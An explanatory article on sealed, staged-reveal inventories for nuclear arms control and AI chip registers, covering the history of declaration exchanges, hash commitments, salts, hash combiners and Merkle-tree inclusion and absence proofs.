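# Sealed inventories for arms control and AI chips: committing to a full declaration and revealing it in stages

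## Why states withhold full inventories and what a sealed one offers

A sealed inventory is a complete list of weapons, sites or other controlled items that its owner commits to now and reveals later in stages. The owner publishes a short string of characters computed from the list. Nobody can read the list from the string, but if the owner changes an entry, anyone who checks that entry against the string will detect the change. Arms-control researchers developed the idea for nuclear warheads and weapon sites, including a version for North Korea, and others have since proposed it for the identifiers of AI chips. It is often called "cryptographic escrow", although no third party needs to hold the data.

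The need for a sealed inventory comes from how states verify arms agreements. Verification starts with a declaration, in which a party lists the items and sites it holds that the agreement covers. The party that makes the declaration and receives the inspectors is the host, and the party that checks is the inspector. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (INF), the 1991 treaty on strategic arms (START I) and the Chemical Weapons Convention all began with a declaration that set the baseline for the agreed reductions.

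An error in the baseline declaration carries into every later count, and it matters more as the arsenal shrinks. Suppose a state with 1,200 warheads declares 1,000 and then dismantles 900 while the inspector watches. The inspector believes 100 remain, when there are actually 300. The 200 undeclared warheads, originally a sixth of the arsenal, are now two thirds of it.

A baseline declaration is correct if every entry matches a real item as described, and complete if every real item the agreement covers has an entry. Suppose a host owns four warheads and declares warheads 1 and 2 in a bunker at one air base and warheads 3 and 4 in a bunker at another. At the second base, the inspector finds that the container marked 4 holds a dummy, so the declaration is incorrect. The fourth real warhead is in a shed that isn't on the list, so the declaration is also incomplete. The declared total of four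 is still accurate, so an accurate total doesn't establish either property. The inspector can test correctness by visiting the listed sites, but visiting the two bunkers won't reveal the warhead in the shed.

A committee of the US National Academies made the same distinction in the National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), using "accuracy" to mean correctness. The committee concluded that inspectors could verify declared stocks at declared sites with high confidence, using methods that already existed or needed only some further development. It judged undeclared weapons and material to be the largest challenge. Fetter and Rusek's 2006 article of the same title, which summarises the study, roughly estimates that China might confidently hide enough nuclear-explosive material for tens of weapons, and Russia enough for hundreds.

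### Four levels of detail, and the case against the detailed ones

A declaration reveals more when it divides the stockpile more finely. The committee's chapter *Nuclear Weapons*, from the National Academies Press, distinguishes four levels of detail.

| Level | What the host declares |
|---|---|
| 1 | The total number of weapons of all types; the numbers assembled, disassembled and in the stockpile for each year since the first test; plans for the next five years |
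| 2 | The number of each weapon type by status (deployed, in active or inactive reserve, retired and awaiting dismantling), the delivery systems for each type, and the same yearly figures and plans type by type |
| 3 | The name and location of every facility that handles weapons, with site maps marking each bunker, launcher or building; the number of each type at each facility; the facilities that used to hold weapons |
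| 4 | For each weapon, its serial number, type, status and current location |

Even level 1 takes some negotiating, since the parties have to agree whether a half-assembled weapon or a test device counts. The committee still found no persuasive security reason for the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty to keep their totals secret. It also pointed out that a total would have been informative at the time, because some official US estimates of the Russian stockpile were uncertain by as much as plus or minus 5,000 weapons. Inspection first becomes possible at level 3, because inspectors need to know where to go. The United States and Russia had already exchanged data at that level on missiles and launchers, but never on warheads in storage.

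In the National Academies Press chapter, the committee thought that level 4, an exchange of itemised lists, was unlikely to receive serious attention in the near future, but that very deep cuts would eventually require it. Deep cuts would require it because a coarser declaration, such as a total, is much easier to falsify. To fake an itemised list, a host has to invent serial numbers, assembly dates and locations that agree with one another, with satellite pictures and with whatever an inspector later finds in the bunker, and then keep them consistent through every update.

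A detailed inventory can also serve as a target list. An adversary who knows where every weapon is may believe it could destroy them all in a first strike. The owner, fearing this, may be tempted to fire before losing them in a crisis. The committee took this worry seriously but argued that it should not stop the United States and Russia from declaring theirs. Each has presumably already found the other's storage sites. Both also have submarines at sea that no first strike could reliably destroy, and missiles in silos that they could launch on warning of an attack.

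This argument seems right for large and varied forces, but it doesn't apply to a state with a few dozen warheads and no submarines on patrol. The National Research Council committee granted that countries with small arsenals have particularly acute concerns about revealing locations.

States have other reasons to withhold inventories. Precise locations and details of how the weapons are guarded would help thieves or terrorists. News of a storage site can attract protesters, which is one reason NATO governments might be reluctant to announce where the US bombs in Europe are. Published numbers can also intensify a rivalry and lead a government to build more. A confidential exchange would address all of these concerns, and it has precedents, such as the confidential declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But confidentiality doesn't reduce the risk of targeting, because the party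 that receives the list is the one the host fears.

### The draft of June 1995

The United States sought a confidential exchange of stockpile data with Russia. After the Soviet Union broke up, American officials worried about the safety of Soviet warheads and nuclear material. In 1992 Senator Joseph Biden introduced an amendment to the Senate's resolution on START I, requiring the president to seek data exchanges and reciprocal inspections covering stockpiled warheads in any further treaty. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed in September 1994 to exchange detailed information on their aggregate stockpiles and repeated the commitment in May 1995.

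A month later the United States presented a draft agreement. As the National Academies Press chapter recounts, it asked for four kinds of figures:

- the current total of nuclear weapons
- the current total of nuclear-explosive materials
- the number of weapons dismantled in each year since 1980
- the type and amount of material produced in each year since 1970

Russia declined to discuss it. James Goodby, who chaired the American side of the joint working group, recalled that some Russian members gave the impression that the scope "went well beyond what they were prepared to consider".

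The warhead part of this draft hardly rises above level 1 on the committee's scale. It covered only totals and a yearly series, with no sites or serial numbers, so fear of a target list can hardly be the whole explanation for the refusal. The committee blamed deep mutual suspicion, the wish to protect sensitive information, and bureaucratic and legal obstacles on both sides. Later attempts also failed. At Helsinki in March 1997 the two presidents agreed that a START III treaty should include transparency about warhead inventories, but when the United States offered a draft protocol in early 2000 the Russians were not interested, and the START III negotiations never began.

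In 1991 and 1992, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) informally pledged to withdraw many of their shorter-range nuclear weapons. They didn't agree on definitions, exchange detailed data or set up any way to check compliance. Some people later accused Russia of redeploying such weapons, which Russia denied. Nobody could settle the dispute because there was no baseline to compare against.

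### Where US-Russian data exchange stands in late 2026

No treaty now obliges the United States and Russia to exchange inventory data. Under New START, which took effect in February 2011, they exchanged data on missiles, launchers and bombers twice a year. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023. The next month, American officials told reporters that they had offered to keep supplying data but would stop because Russia had refused to supply its own (Fortune, 2023). Russia also stopped sending notifications and missile-test telemetry, and the United States responded with countermeasures (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it. The Russian Foreign Ministry holds that neither party has any remaining obligations under it (*Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the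 Expiration*, 2026).

Some older arrangements for reducing the risk of accidental war survive. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* mentions that the United States and Russia notify each other before certain missile launches and that each runs a risk reduction centre around the clock. The Arms Control Association reported that Russia had promised in 2023 to keep sending launch notices under a 1988 agreement. These notices are useful, but they cover upcoming launches and give no information about what a country keeps in its bunkers.

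No new exchange is in sight either. The American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they gave no time frame and announced no arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said he saw no grounds to talk about starting a formal dialogue on nuclear arms control, either with the United States alone or with China as well, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026). A Kremlin aide, Yuri Ushakov, then confirmed that no separate three-way consultations were planned, according to Bashinform's *Ушаков* (2026). France may also be disclosing less. President Macron announced in March 2026 that his country would no longer publish the size of its arsenal, according to VietNamNet's *Nga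 cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát*, which draws on the Russian broadcaster RT.

### The proposal for secure declarations

Gaps like the one that opened in 2023 were a large part of the committee's concern in a passage headed "Secure Declarations". If two states climb the four levels in order, giving more detail as they come to trust each other, they reach high confidence only at the top, because the early declarations are easier to fake. Getting there could take many years, and in the meantime both sides go on assembling and dismantling weapons without exchanging detailed records that the other could check later. Deeper trust depends on information that the states will not exchange until they trust each other more, which the committee called a "chicken-and-egg" dilemma.

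The National Academies Press chapter proposed that states hand over their declarations before letting the other side read them. From an early date and at regular intervals, states would exchange complete declarations in a form that only the declaring state could open. Each declaration would contain one record per weapon, with its serial number, type, date of assembly, location and status. The declaring state could encrypt each record under a separate key, or keep the record at home and give the inspector a digital fingerprint of it (a hash).

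The host would then open selected records, either as a sample or on an agreed schedule, and inspectors would visit the sites to check the records. If the opened records kept proving accurate, inspectors would come to trust the rest of the list while most of it stayed sealed. The number of records would reveal the total number of weapons, so a state that wanted to hide that total too could add many filler records.

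The committee had in mind the objection that declaring weapon locations would expose a state to targeting. Earlier in the chapter, it cites cryptography, alongside submarines and silo missiles, as a reason why this need not happen. With cryptography, the host need not reveal the location of every weapon in advance. Unlike the other two reasons, this one does not depend on having a large arsenal, so a small nuclear state could use it as well as a large one. The state still has to show some locations eventually, but it can show a few at a time and perhaps move the weapons afterwards.

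Sealing does not remove every reason a state might have for refusing to declare. The committee observed that an early declaration forces a state to decide then whether to be truthful, which limits its room to cheat later or makes later cheating easier to detect. This helps inspectors, but a state that wants to keep its options open loses something by sealing a declaration, even if it is never opened. If this was part of Russia's thinking in 1995, cryptography would not have made the draft acceptable to it.

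The chips that train and run advanced AI systems raise a similar problem. An agreement to limit the computing power available for AI might well need a count of accelerators, the specialised processors that do most of the arithmetic, and some record of where they are. The owners are often companies that treat the numbers, chip models and locations as trade secrets. A competitor could use a full list to estimate what the owner is able to train, roughly what it has spent and where it is expanding. The harm is more commercial than military, and the list could run to millions of entries, compared with thousands for a nuclear arsenal. But the inspector still wants a complete list at the start, and the owner still does not want to hand over a readable one. A sealed register of chip identifiers would be meant to satisfy both.

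The host commits to its full inventory now and reveals parts of it later. The committee compared this to a sealed bid, which a bidder deposits before a deadline and the auctioneer opens afterwards, except that this envelope opens only with the bidder's cooperation. The host with the four-line list would seal all four lines today. If the inspector asks for line 4 a year from now, the host shows only that line. The inspector confirms that it is the line the host sealed, then drives to the second air base to look in the container.

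## How a declaration is sealed with hash functions

To seal its inventory, the host runs each entry through a hash function, a public procedure that turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the hash. SHA-256, an American standard, produces 256 bits (64 characters in the usual notation) whether the input is one line or a whole archive. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing one digit of a serial number gives a completely different one. Anyone can hash a known entry in a fraction of a second, but there is no known practical way to run the procedure backwards.

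When the host later shows an entry, the inspector hashes it and compares the result with the string received at the start. Cryptographers call this arrangement a commitment.

### Binding and hiding

Perry (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, which proposes a system for tracking individual warheads, defines a commitment by two operations:

- Commit(m, r) → C. The host combines a message m, such as one entry, with a secret random value r, and publishes the result C.
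- Open(C, m, r) → true or false. The host reveals m and r, and the inspector checks that they produce C.

With a hash function H, the simplest version is C = H(r ‖ m), where r is a random value called the salt and ‖ joins the two strings end to end.

A commitment C to a message m is binding if the host, having published C, cannot find a different message that also opens it. It is hiding if someone who has only C cannot work out m. Suppose the host seals the line "warhead 4, second air base". Binding protects the inspector by preventing the host from later claiming that the line said "warhead 4, shed". Hiding protects the host by preventing the inspector from learning the location before the host opens the line.

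Pietrzak (2007) notes in *Robust Combiners* that a commitment scheme can be perfectly binding or perfectly hiding, meaning secure even against unlimited computing power, but not both. If only one message matches C, an inspector with unlimited computing power could find it by trying every message. If several messages match, a host with the same power could find a second one and open that instead. A hash is shorter than many of the messages it can stand for, so some different messages must share a hash, and binding depends on the host being unable to find them.

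The committee in the National Academies Press chapter offered encryption as an alternative to a commitment. Someone with the right key can recover an encrypted record, but nobody can recover an entry from its hash, so a host that loses its records or its salts can no longer open the declaration. Encryption, however, doesn't always bind the host to its original record. In the one-time pad, the sender adds a random key as long as the message, character by character. Some other key would produce the same scrambled text from any other message of that length, so a dishonest host could "decrypt" the record to any message of the same length. A state using encryption to seal its records would have to choose a method that rules this out.

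Key escrow also differs from a sealed inventory, because a third party holds a copy of the decryption key and can release it without the owner's help. A host that seals its own inventory can refuse to open it.

A digital signature shows who issued a message and that nobody has altered it since, but it does not hide the message. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, by Philippe, Glaser and Felten, proposes a way to seal a North Korean declaration and suggests that the host also sign its commitment so that it cannot later deny having made it.

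### Guessing an unsalted entry

Without the salt, an inspector could uncover the entries by hashing every possibility. Suppose each entry consists of a four-digit serial number and one of 1,500 bunkers that satellites have already found. That allows 10,000 × 1,500 = 15 million possible entries. A machine that computes 100 million hashes a second can hash them all in 0.15 seconds. The inspector can keep the results in a table and look up every hash in the declaration, so reading a thousand entries takes barely more work than reading one.

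People have often made this mistake with personal data. *Hashing PII does not protect privacy* (Cook, 2019) shows how a hash can be identified as that of the name ACHILLES by searching for it in a table of about 2,000 hashed first names. Cook also points out that American social security numbers have nine digits, so there are only a billion to try. The machine above would need ten seconds. A reader commenting on *Risks of Not Understanding a One-Way Function* (Schneier, 2014) noted that Virginia's usual vehicle registration format of three letters and four digits allows about 176 million plates. The same machine could try them all in less than two seconds. In 2024 staff at the FTC, the American consumer-protection agency, were still warning companies that hashing such identifiers does not make them anonymous.

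A salt defeats the attack because the inspector has to guess the salt as well as the entry. A salt of 256 random bits has about 10^77 possible values. Testing the single guess "warhead 4, second air base" with all of them would take the same machine about 10^69 seconds.

The salt must be both random and secret. Felten (2012), who later worked on the North Korean proposal, gave these as the two conditions for a strong guarantee. Password salts are usually not secret, because websites store each one next to its hash. Such a salt stops an attacker from using one table of hashes against every user, but the attacker can still guess at one user's password. For an inventory with only 15 million possible entries, a visible salt would add 0.15 seconds per entry to an attacker's work.

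Each entry also needs its own salt. If the whole list shared one, opening the first entry would reveal the salt for all the others, and the inspector could go back to guessing. A host with a long list may not want to store a separate random number for every field, so Perry derives the salts from one long-term secret key. A keyed function takes the entry's number and the field's number and produces a salt. Without the key, the salts look random, and seeing some of them doesn't help predict the rest. But anyone who steals the key can calculate every salt.

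Even an entry that records nothing needs a salt. Philippe and colleagues divide the map of North Korea into 151,200 points and seal an entry for each, although they expect only about 100 to 200 points to have a site. Without salts, all the empty entries would have the same hash, and the few hashes that differed would mark the targets. Adding coordinates to each empty entry would make the hashes differ, but the inspector could still hash "nothing here" for every point in about 1.5 thousandths of a second and see which points failed to match. A Merkle tree condenses the hashes into one published value, so the inspector doesn't receive them all at the start, but each opening exposes a few more. Filler records that a host adds to disguise its total need salts for the same reason.

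### What it costs to break a hash

A salt is enough to stop guessing attacks, which exploit predictable entries. Other attacks target the hash function itself, and the amount of computation they need depends on n, the number of bits in the hash.

| Attack | What the attacker starts with | What the attacker must find | Cost by brute force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | Free choice of inputs | Any two different inputs with the same hash | About 2^(n/2) hashes |
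| Second preimage | One particular input | A different input with the same hash | About 2^n hashes |
| Preimage | A hash | An input that produces it | About 2^n hashes |

Finding a collision takes fewer attempts than finding a second preimage because any two inputs can supply the match. Among k hashes of n bits there are roughly k²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1 in 2^n, so a match becomes likely once k reaches about 2^(n/2). With a toy 32-bit hash, the host would find a collision after about 65,000 attempts, in under a thousandth of a second at the earlier rate. A second preimage would take about 4 billion attempts, or 43 seconds. With SHA-256, even a collision would take about 2^128 attempts, or about 10^23 years on the same machine.

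The inspector would want a preimage, because it might reveal a sealed entry. The host would want a collision if it has not yet committed, or a second preimage if it has.

To cheat, the host only needs to find a collision, which is two inputs with the same hash. Before committing, it prepares two versions of line 4, one with the warhead in the bunker at the second air base and one with it in the shed. The host tries one salt after another with each version until a bunker version and a shed version give the same hash, and then publishes that hash. It keeps the warhead in the shed and a dummy in the bunker. A year later, the host opens the shed version if the inspector has noticed the shed, and the bunker version otherwise.

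A host that commits honestly and then changes its mind has a much harder task. Its hash is already fixed, so it has to find a second preimage, which takes about 2^n attempts. The glossary in the paper by Philippe and colleagues blurs this difference by defining collision resistance as the difficulty of matching a given input, which is second-preimage resistance. An inspector who tested a hash function only by that definition could miss a host that had prepared two versions with the same hash.

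These figures hold only if the attacker has nothing better than brute force. Hash functions weaken as researchers find flaws in them, and the first successful attacks are usually collisions. Cryptographers had expected a collision in SHA-1, an older American standard, for years before researchers produced two different PDF files with the same hash. In 2018, Philippe and colleagues knew of no successful preimage attack on any hash function that the American standards agency NIST recommended. They argue that new collision attacks would threaten past declarations only if they also led to second preimages. This is true if the host learned of the attack after it committed, but a state might have discovered the attack years before anyone published it, and the inspector could not tell.

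If a hash function starts to look doubtful, the host can commit to the same list again using a stronger function, as Philippe and colleagues suggest. The host should then open each entry against both the old and new commitments, because an entry altered in the new list will not match its old hash. This works only while finding second preimages under the old function remains infeasible, so the parties should agree in advance on what would trigger a new commitment.

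Committing again doesn't restore hiding, because the inspector can keep the old hashes for decades in case someone finds a way to read them. A long salt reduces this danger. If the salt is much longer than the hash, and the function behaves like a random one, every possible entry will match the hash under many salts, so even an unlimited search couldn't identify the real entry.

### The inspector's random number

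Philippe and colleagues include in each sealed entry a second random number, which the inspector or another outside party supplies. Unlike the salt, this number isn't secret. It prevents the host from presenting an old commitment as new. Suppose the inspector generates the number on 1 March and receives the commitment on 8 March. The host must have computed the commitment during that week, because nobody could have known the number earlier.

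The number dates only the sealing, so a host could hash a ten-year-old list with this week's number. The entry should therefore also state the date it describes, so that an out-of-date entry counts as false when the inspector checks it.

The inspector's number also makes prepared collisions harder to use. A host that had spent years finding two colliding entries would have to start again, because both entries must now contain a number it couldn't have predicted. The number should come at the beginning of the message. SHA-256 and many other functions process a message block by block, so if two beginnings of the same length already collide, adding the same number to the end of both leaves them colliding. If the host has a fast method that produces collisions for any beginning, the number won't help.

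### When the parties distrust each other's standards

So far the two sides have agreed on a hash function, but they may not. American and Russian officials have long worried that the other country's cryptographic standards contain deliberate weaknesses. Perry therefore hashes everything twice, with SHA-256 and with the Russian standard GOST R 34.11-94, and joins the results:

H(x) = SHA-256(x) ‖ GOST(x)

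Cryptographers call a construction like this a combiner. It adds little work. In Perry's prototype, committing to one record took 157 milliseconds on average, and the commitment was 79 bytes long. Perry claims that a weakness in one function doesn't affect overall security, because an attacker would have to break both.

The claim is correct for collisions. If the host finds two different entries with the same joined hash, both halves of the hash match, so the host has found a collision in both SHA-256 and GOST. If either function resists collisions, the joined hash does too, and the commitment stays binding.

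Pietrzak shows that when a host commits to the same message with two schemes and joins the results, the combination stops hiding the message if either scheme leaks. Pietrzak compares a combiner to a bicycle with two kinds of lock, where a thief needs the tools for both. That comparison fits binding but not hiding, because breaking one scheme is enough to reveal the message.

In Perry's design, both functions receive the same salt followed by the same field of the record. If one function leaked only the salt, the inspector could still work out the field by guessing entries and checking them against the half of the hash made by the other, sound function. Trying all 15 million possible entries would again take 0.15 seconds.

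The GOST half protects a Russian inspector who distrusts SHA-256, because it stops an American host from exploiting a secret flaw in SHA-256 to change its list. But it also puts the host at risk, because the host has to put its secrets through a function that the inspector's government chose. If that function leaks in a way only Russia understands, adding it has made the host worse off. Nobody has publicly shown such a leak in either function, and Perry's security argument treats the hash as an ideal random function, which would leak nothing. But the parties use two functions because they aren't willing to assume that both are ideal.

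Research on combiners offers ways around the problem. Herzberg (2002), in *Folklore, Practice and Theory of Robust Combiners*, showed that copying a message into two schemes protects binding, while applying one scheme after the other (a cascade) protects hiding. Neither method protects both properties, so he built new combiners from the two.

Pietrzak explains a version that uses three commitment schemes and works as long as any two are sound. Its building block splits the entry m into two pieces. The host picks a random string s, commits to s with one scheme, and commits to m ⊕ s with another, where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and writes 1 wherever they differ. An inspector who breaks one scheme gets either s or m ⊕ s, and each looks random without the other. But splitting alone weakens binding, because a host that can change either piece can change the entry.

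With schemes A, B and C, the host makes and publishes three split commitments, one for each pair of schemes. Suppose C is unsound. Every pair contains A or B, so every split commitment still hides the entry. The split between A and B uses two sound schemes, so it is also binding, and it fixes the entry for the whole set. This takes six commitments instead of one.

For this, the United States and Russia would have to agree on a third scheme, perhaps with a hash function from neither country. In 2007, Pietrzak listed as an open problem how to build an efficient combiner that needs only one of two commitment schemes to be sound.

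Another approach repairs the joined hash itself. Fischlin, Lehmann and Pietrzak (2013), in *Robust Multi-Property Combiners for Hash Functions*, join the two hashes end to end and then scramble the result. The scrambling is reversible, so two inputs collide after it only if they collided before, and the commitment stays binding. The scrambling also uses both hash functions, mixed with ⊕, so the output looks random to anyone without the secret key if either function's output does. The basic design doesn't guarantee that the combination is hard to run backwards. That guarantee requires an extra step and a fixed limit on the length of the input, which an inventory made of standard forms could easily meet. The output can't be much shorter than the two hashes together, so two 256-bit functions give about 512 bits.

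Philippe and colleagues had this kind of combiner in mind for their escrow, so their proposal is stronger on this point than simple joining. A commitment would use the salt as the secret key, and the host picks the salt, so the designers would still have to prove that a badly chosen salt can't weaken binding.

### False declarations

A hash function accepts any input, so the commitment will be binding and hiding even if the host seals a false line about warhead 4 and leaves a shed off the list. When the host opens line 4, the inspector's check will return "true", because the check compares the line only with the hash, not with the warhead.

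Perry accepts that any such system depends on accurate data and proposes to take it from the databases that the two countries already use to manage their warheads, DIAMONDS in the United States and AICMS in Russia. Both countries have good reason to keep these accurate, since a wrong record could lead to a lost or stolen weapon. Perry adds that satellites and other intelligence could expose a fake. The risk of loss or theft shows only that the working database is probably accurate. A state could still seal an edited copy that its own staff never rely on. Satellites and inspectors would then have to expose the edited copy, and the commitment would help them by preventing the host from correcting the list after learning what they had found.

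## How one entry is opened without showing the others

The simplest way to seal an inventory is to hash it as one file. The host joins all the lines, adds a salt and publishes the hash. This hides everything, including the number of lines. But if the inspector asks for line 4, the host has to hand over every line, because the inspector needs the complete file to recompute the hash. Philippe and colleagues consider this design first and reject it for that reason.

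The host can instead hash each line separately and publish the list of hashes. *Managing Sensitive Information for Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (Glaser, 2021), a set of slides by one of the designers of the North Korean escrow, shows a list of 16 items, each represented only by a 64-character hash. In a second version of the list, the host has replaced the hashes of items 3, 8, 9 and 11 with the entries themselves. Each entry gives the location (Site C), what looks like a warhead type (W99) and a time, with a random-looking string at each end. The inspector can hash these four entries and compare the results with the first list, while the other 12 items stay sealed.

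Anyone who sees this list can count the items and may also learn something from their order. If the host had sorted the list by site, and items 3 and 6 turned out to be at Site C, then items 4 and 5 would have to be there too. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025) is an internet standard that uses the same design for digital identity documents, so that people can show their address without showing their date of birth. It requires the issuer to hide the original order of the fields, for example by sorting the hashes alphabetically. This works because a hash's alphabetical position reveals nothing about the entry behind it.

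### Building a tree and checking one entry

A Merkle tree combines the advantages of both designs, since the host publishes a single hash but can still open one entry at a time. Suppose the inventory has eight entries, and the fourth still reads "warhead 4, second air base".

1. The host hashes each entry with its salt, which gives eight hashes, h1 to h8. These are the leaves of the tree.
2. It joins the leaves in pairs and hashes each pair, so h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2), and likewise for h34, h56 and h78.
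3. It pairs the results again to get h1234 = H(h12 ‖ h34) and h5678 = H(h56 ‖ h78).
4. It hashes the last pair to get the root, R = H(h1234 ‖ h5678), and publishes R.

```
                     R
             /               \
         h1234               h5678
        /     \             /     \
     h12       h34       h56       h78
     / \       / \       / \       / \
   h1   h2   h3   h4   h5   h6   h7   h8
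```

To open entry 4, the host sends the entry, its salt, its position and three hashes: h3, h12 and h5678. These three hashes are the inclusion proof. The inspector then works up the tree:

1. Hash entry 4 with its salt to get h4.
2. Compute h34 = H(h3 ‖ h4).
3. Compute h1234 = H(h12 ‖ h34).
4. Compute H(h1234 ‖ h5678) and check that it equals R.

The inspector can't read any of the other seven entries from this proof, since h3 is the hash of a salted entry and the other two are hashes of hashes. The host also can't substitute a false entry 4 without finding a hash collision. If the false entry and three invented hashes still produced R, two different inputs somewhere between the leaf and the root would have the same hash.

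Philippe and colleagues illustrate the procedure with four sites, but the caption to their diagram lists the wrong hash. To open site 4, the host needs to supply the hash of the pair containing sites 1 and 2. The caption instead lists the hash of the pair containing sites 3 and 4, which the inspector can compute anyway.

Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. Eight entries need three hashes, 1,024 need ten, and a million need 20, because 2^20 is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof for one of a million entries is 640 bytes, or 1,280 bytes if the parties join SHA-256 and GOST hashes, as Perry proposes.

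| Design, with a million entries | Published at the start | Sent to open one entry | What the inspector learns about the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hash of the file | 32 bytes | The whole file | Nothing until the host opens the file, then everything |
| List of hashes | 32 megabytes | The entry and its salt | The exact number of lines |
| Merkle tree | 32 bytes | The entry, its salt and 640 bytes of hashes | An upper limit |

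Entries that the host opens together can share hashes. Opening entries 3 and 4 in one proof takes two hashes, h12 and h5678, while two separate proofs would take six. Perry uses this within a single warhead's record, where each field is a leaf, so the host can open the location and the last operation together and leave the other fields sealed. A host that puts all the entries for one site side by side gets the shortest proofs, but the entries' positions then leak information, as they do in a list sorted by site.

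### Why entries and pairs need different hashes

The tree described so far has a flaw. Suppose each salted entry is 64 bytes long, the same length as a pair of hashes. It consists of 61 bytes of salt followed by a three-byte code for the record, which is enough for the 15 million possible entries in the earlier example. Before committing, the host tries different salts for entry 4 until h4 ends in the three bytes that stand for "warhead 4, shed". Three bytes have about 17 million combinations, so the machine that computes 100 million hashes a second would need about 0.17 seconds.

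The string h3 ‖ h4 now also works as an entry. The host can open the real entry 4 with a proof of three hashes. If the inspector has found the shed, the host can instead present h3 ‖ h4 as an entry that says "warhead 4, shed", with h12 and h5678 as its proof. Both openings produce R.

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), a specification for public logs of website security certificates, prevents this by hashing entries and pairs differently. It puts a byte with value 0 before every entry and a byte with value 1 before every pair. The same 64 bytes then hash differently as an entry and as a pair, so the trick fails unless the host can find a real collision.

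These prefixes don't stop the host from adding a hidden branch. Where h4 should be, the host could put the hash of a pair of leaves, one containing the bunker version of entry 4 and the other the shed version. It could then open either one with a proof of four hashes. To prevent this, the inspector must know how many positions the tree has when the host publishes the root, and must reject any proof of the wrong length. Laurie and colleagues' checking procedure does this. Neither Philippe and colleagues nor Perry describe prefixes, but their trees have a fixed number of levels, so a strict check on proof length would stop both tricks.

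### Hiding the number of entries

Dummy entries can also hide the number of warheads in a tree. A host with 600 warheads might use a tree with 1,024 positions, fill the other 424 with dummies and shuffle all the entries. The inspector then knows only that there are at most 1,024 warheads.

Fett and colleagues recommend adding dummies, which they call decoy digests, wherever the number of fields could reveal something. In one of their examples, a person's record has six sealed fields and the address inside it has four. The issuer adds two decoys to the record and four to the address, so that each shows eight hashes. The decoys make the document longer. A Merkle tree avoids most of that extra length, because doubling the number of positions adds only 32 bytes to each proof.

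The identity standard creates a decoy by hashing a random number, and nobody ever opens it. This would be a poor choice for an arms inventory, because a host could avoid opening an awkward entry by claiming it was a decoy, and the inspector couldn't check. Each decoy should therefore be a proper sealed entry marked "empty", which the host can open on request.

If the host can open dummy entries and the inspector chooses positions at random, the dummies don't hide the number of warheads for long. Suppose the inspector picks 64 of the 1,024 positions and finds 38 warheads. The best estimate of the total is 38/64 × 1,024 = 608, and the true figure probably lies within about 120 of that, a range that narrows with each further opening.

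Perry has another way to hide the count. The host sends a new commitment whenever something happens to a warhead, and the commitment doesn't show which warhead it concerns, so the inspector can't tell many warheads from a few that move often. But the system begins with an exchange of commitments to every warhead's initial record. If the host sends one per warhead, the inspector can count them, so the host would need dummies here too.

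### A tree laid over a map

So far the host has only proved that an entry is in the inventory. An inspector who suspects the shed wants to know whether the inventory leaves it out. With an ordinary sealed list or a Merkle tree with unsorted entries, the host can't prove that the shed is missing without opening every entry, because any sealed entry might be the shed.

Philippe and colleagues solve the problem by giving each point on their map of North Korea its own leaf. The map is a grid covering 37.5 to 43.5 degrees north and 124 to 131 degrees east, with points one minute of latitude and longitude apart. Existing arms-control agreements use the same precision for coordinates. The grid has 7 × 60 × 6 × 60 = 151,200 points, each representing about one square mile.

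A point's coordinates fix its place in the tree. The host counts the minutes east and south from the north-west corner, writes each number in binary with nine digits and joins the two. For a point 105 minutes east and 222 minutes south:

- 105 in binary is 001101001.
- 222 in binary is 011011110.
- The path is 001101001011011110.

Starting at the root, the host goes left for each 0 and right for each 1, and reaches the leaf for that point after 18 steps. The leaf contains a sealed description of the site, or a sealed statement that nothing is there. The inclusion proof consists of 18 hashes, or 576 bytes.

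If the inspector suspects there is a shed at a particular point, it sends the coordinates, and the host opens the leaf at the end of the path for those coordinates. If the leaf reads "nothing here", the host has proved that the inventory lists no site there, because such a site could properly appear only in that leaf. This is called an absence proof. The inspector learns nothing about the surrounding points, because each has its own salt.

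An absence proof shows only that the inventory doesn't list a site at a given location. A warhead may still be there. But the host committed to a specific statement about that location, rather than just leaving it out, before it knew anyone would ask.

The parties need a strict rule for which grid point a site belongs to. Suppose the shed stands halfway between two points, and the host has listed it under the eastern one. If the inspector asks about the western one, the host can truthfully open a leaf marked "nothing here". The parties could agree on how to round coordinates, or the inspector could ask for the neighbouring points as well. A base that covers several square miles needs a similar rule.

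The grid also hides the number of sites, since the tree has the same shape whether the country has ten sites or a thousand. Opening random points wouldn't reveal much, because only about one point in a thousand is likely to have a site. For the same reason, an inspector can't use random grid points to choose which sites to visit.

### When there are too many possible entries

A host can easily store 151,200 leaves, but not one for every possible serial number. A serial number of 12 letters and digits has 36^12, or about 5 × 10^18, possible values, and storing a 32-byte hash for each would take about 150 billion gigabytes. Philippe and colleagues acknowledge that larger spaces of possible values would need a different structure.

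The host can sort the entries by serial number before building the tree. Suppose the host holds warheads 1042, 1187, 1350 and 1822, and the inspector asks about 1200. The host opens 1187 at position 2 and 1350 at position 3. The positions are adjacent, so if the list is in order, 1200 isn't on it.

This proof reveals two real serial numbers. It also reveals that the host has no warhead numbered between them and that exactly two of its warheads have numbers below 1200. The inspector can then ask about 1351 and learn that the next number is 1822. The inspector could learn every serial number on the list this way, so the parties would have to limit the number of questions. The host can still keep locations and types sealed if it hashes them separately from the serial numbers.

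Sorting exposes duplicates. Suppose the host lists warhead 1187 twice, at two different bases, so that it can open whichever entry suits it. A sorted tree puts the two copies next to each other, so an inspector who always asks for an entry together with its neighbours will see both. In a shuffled tree, the second copy could be at any position that is still sealed.

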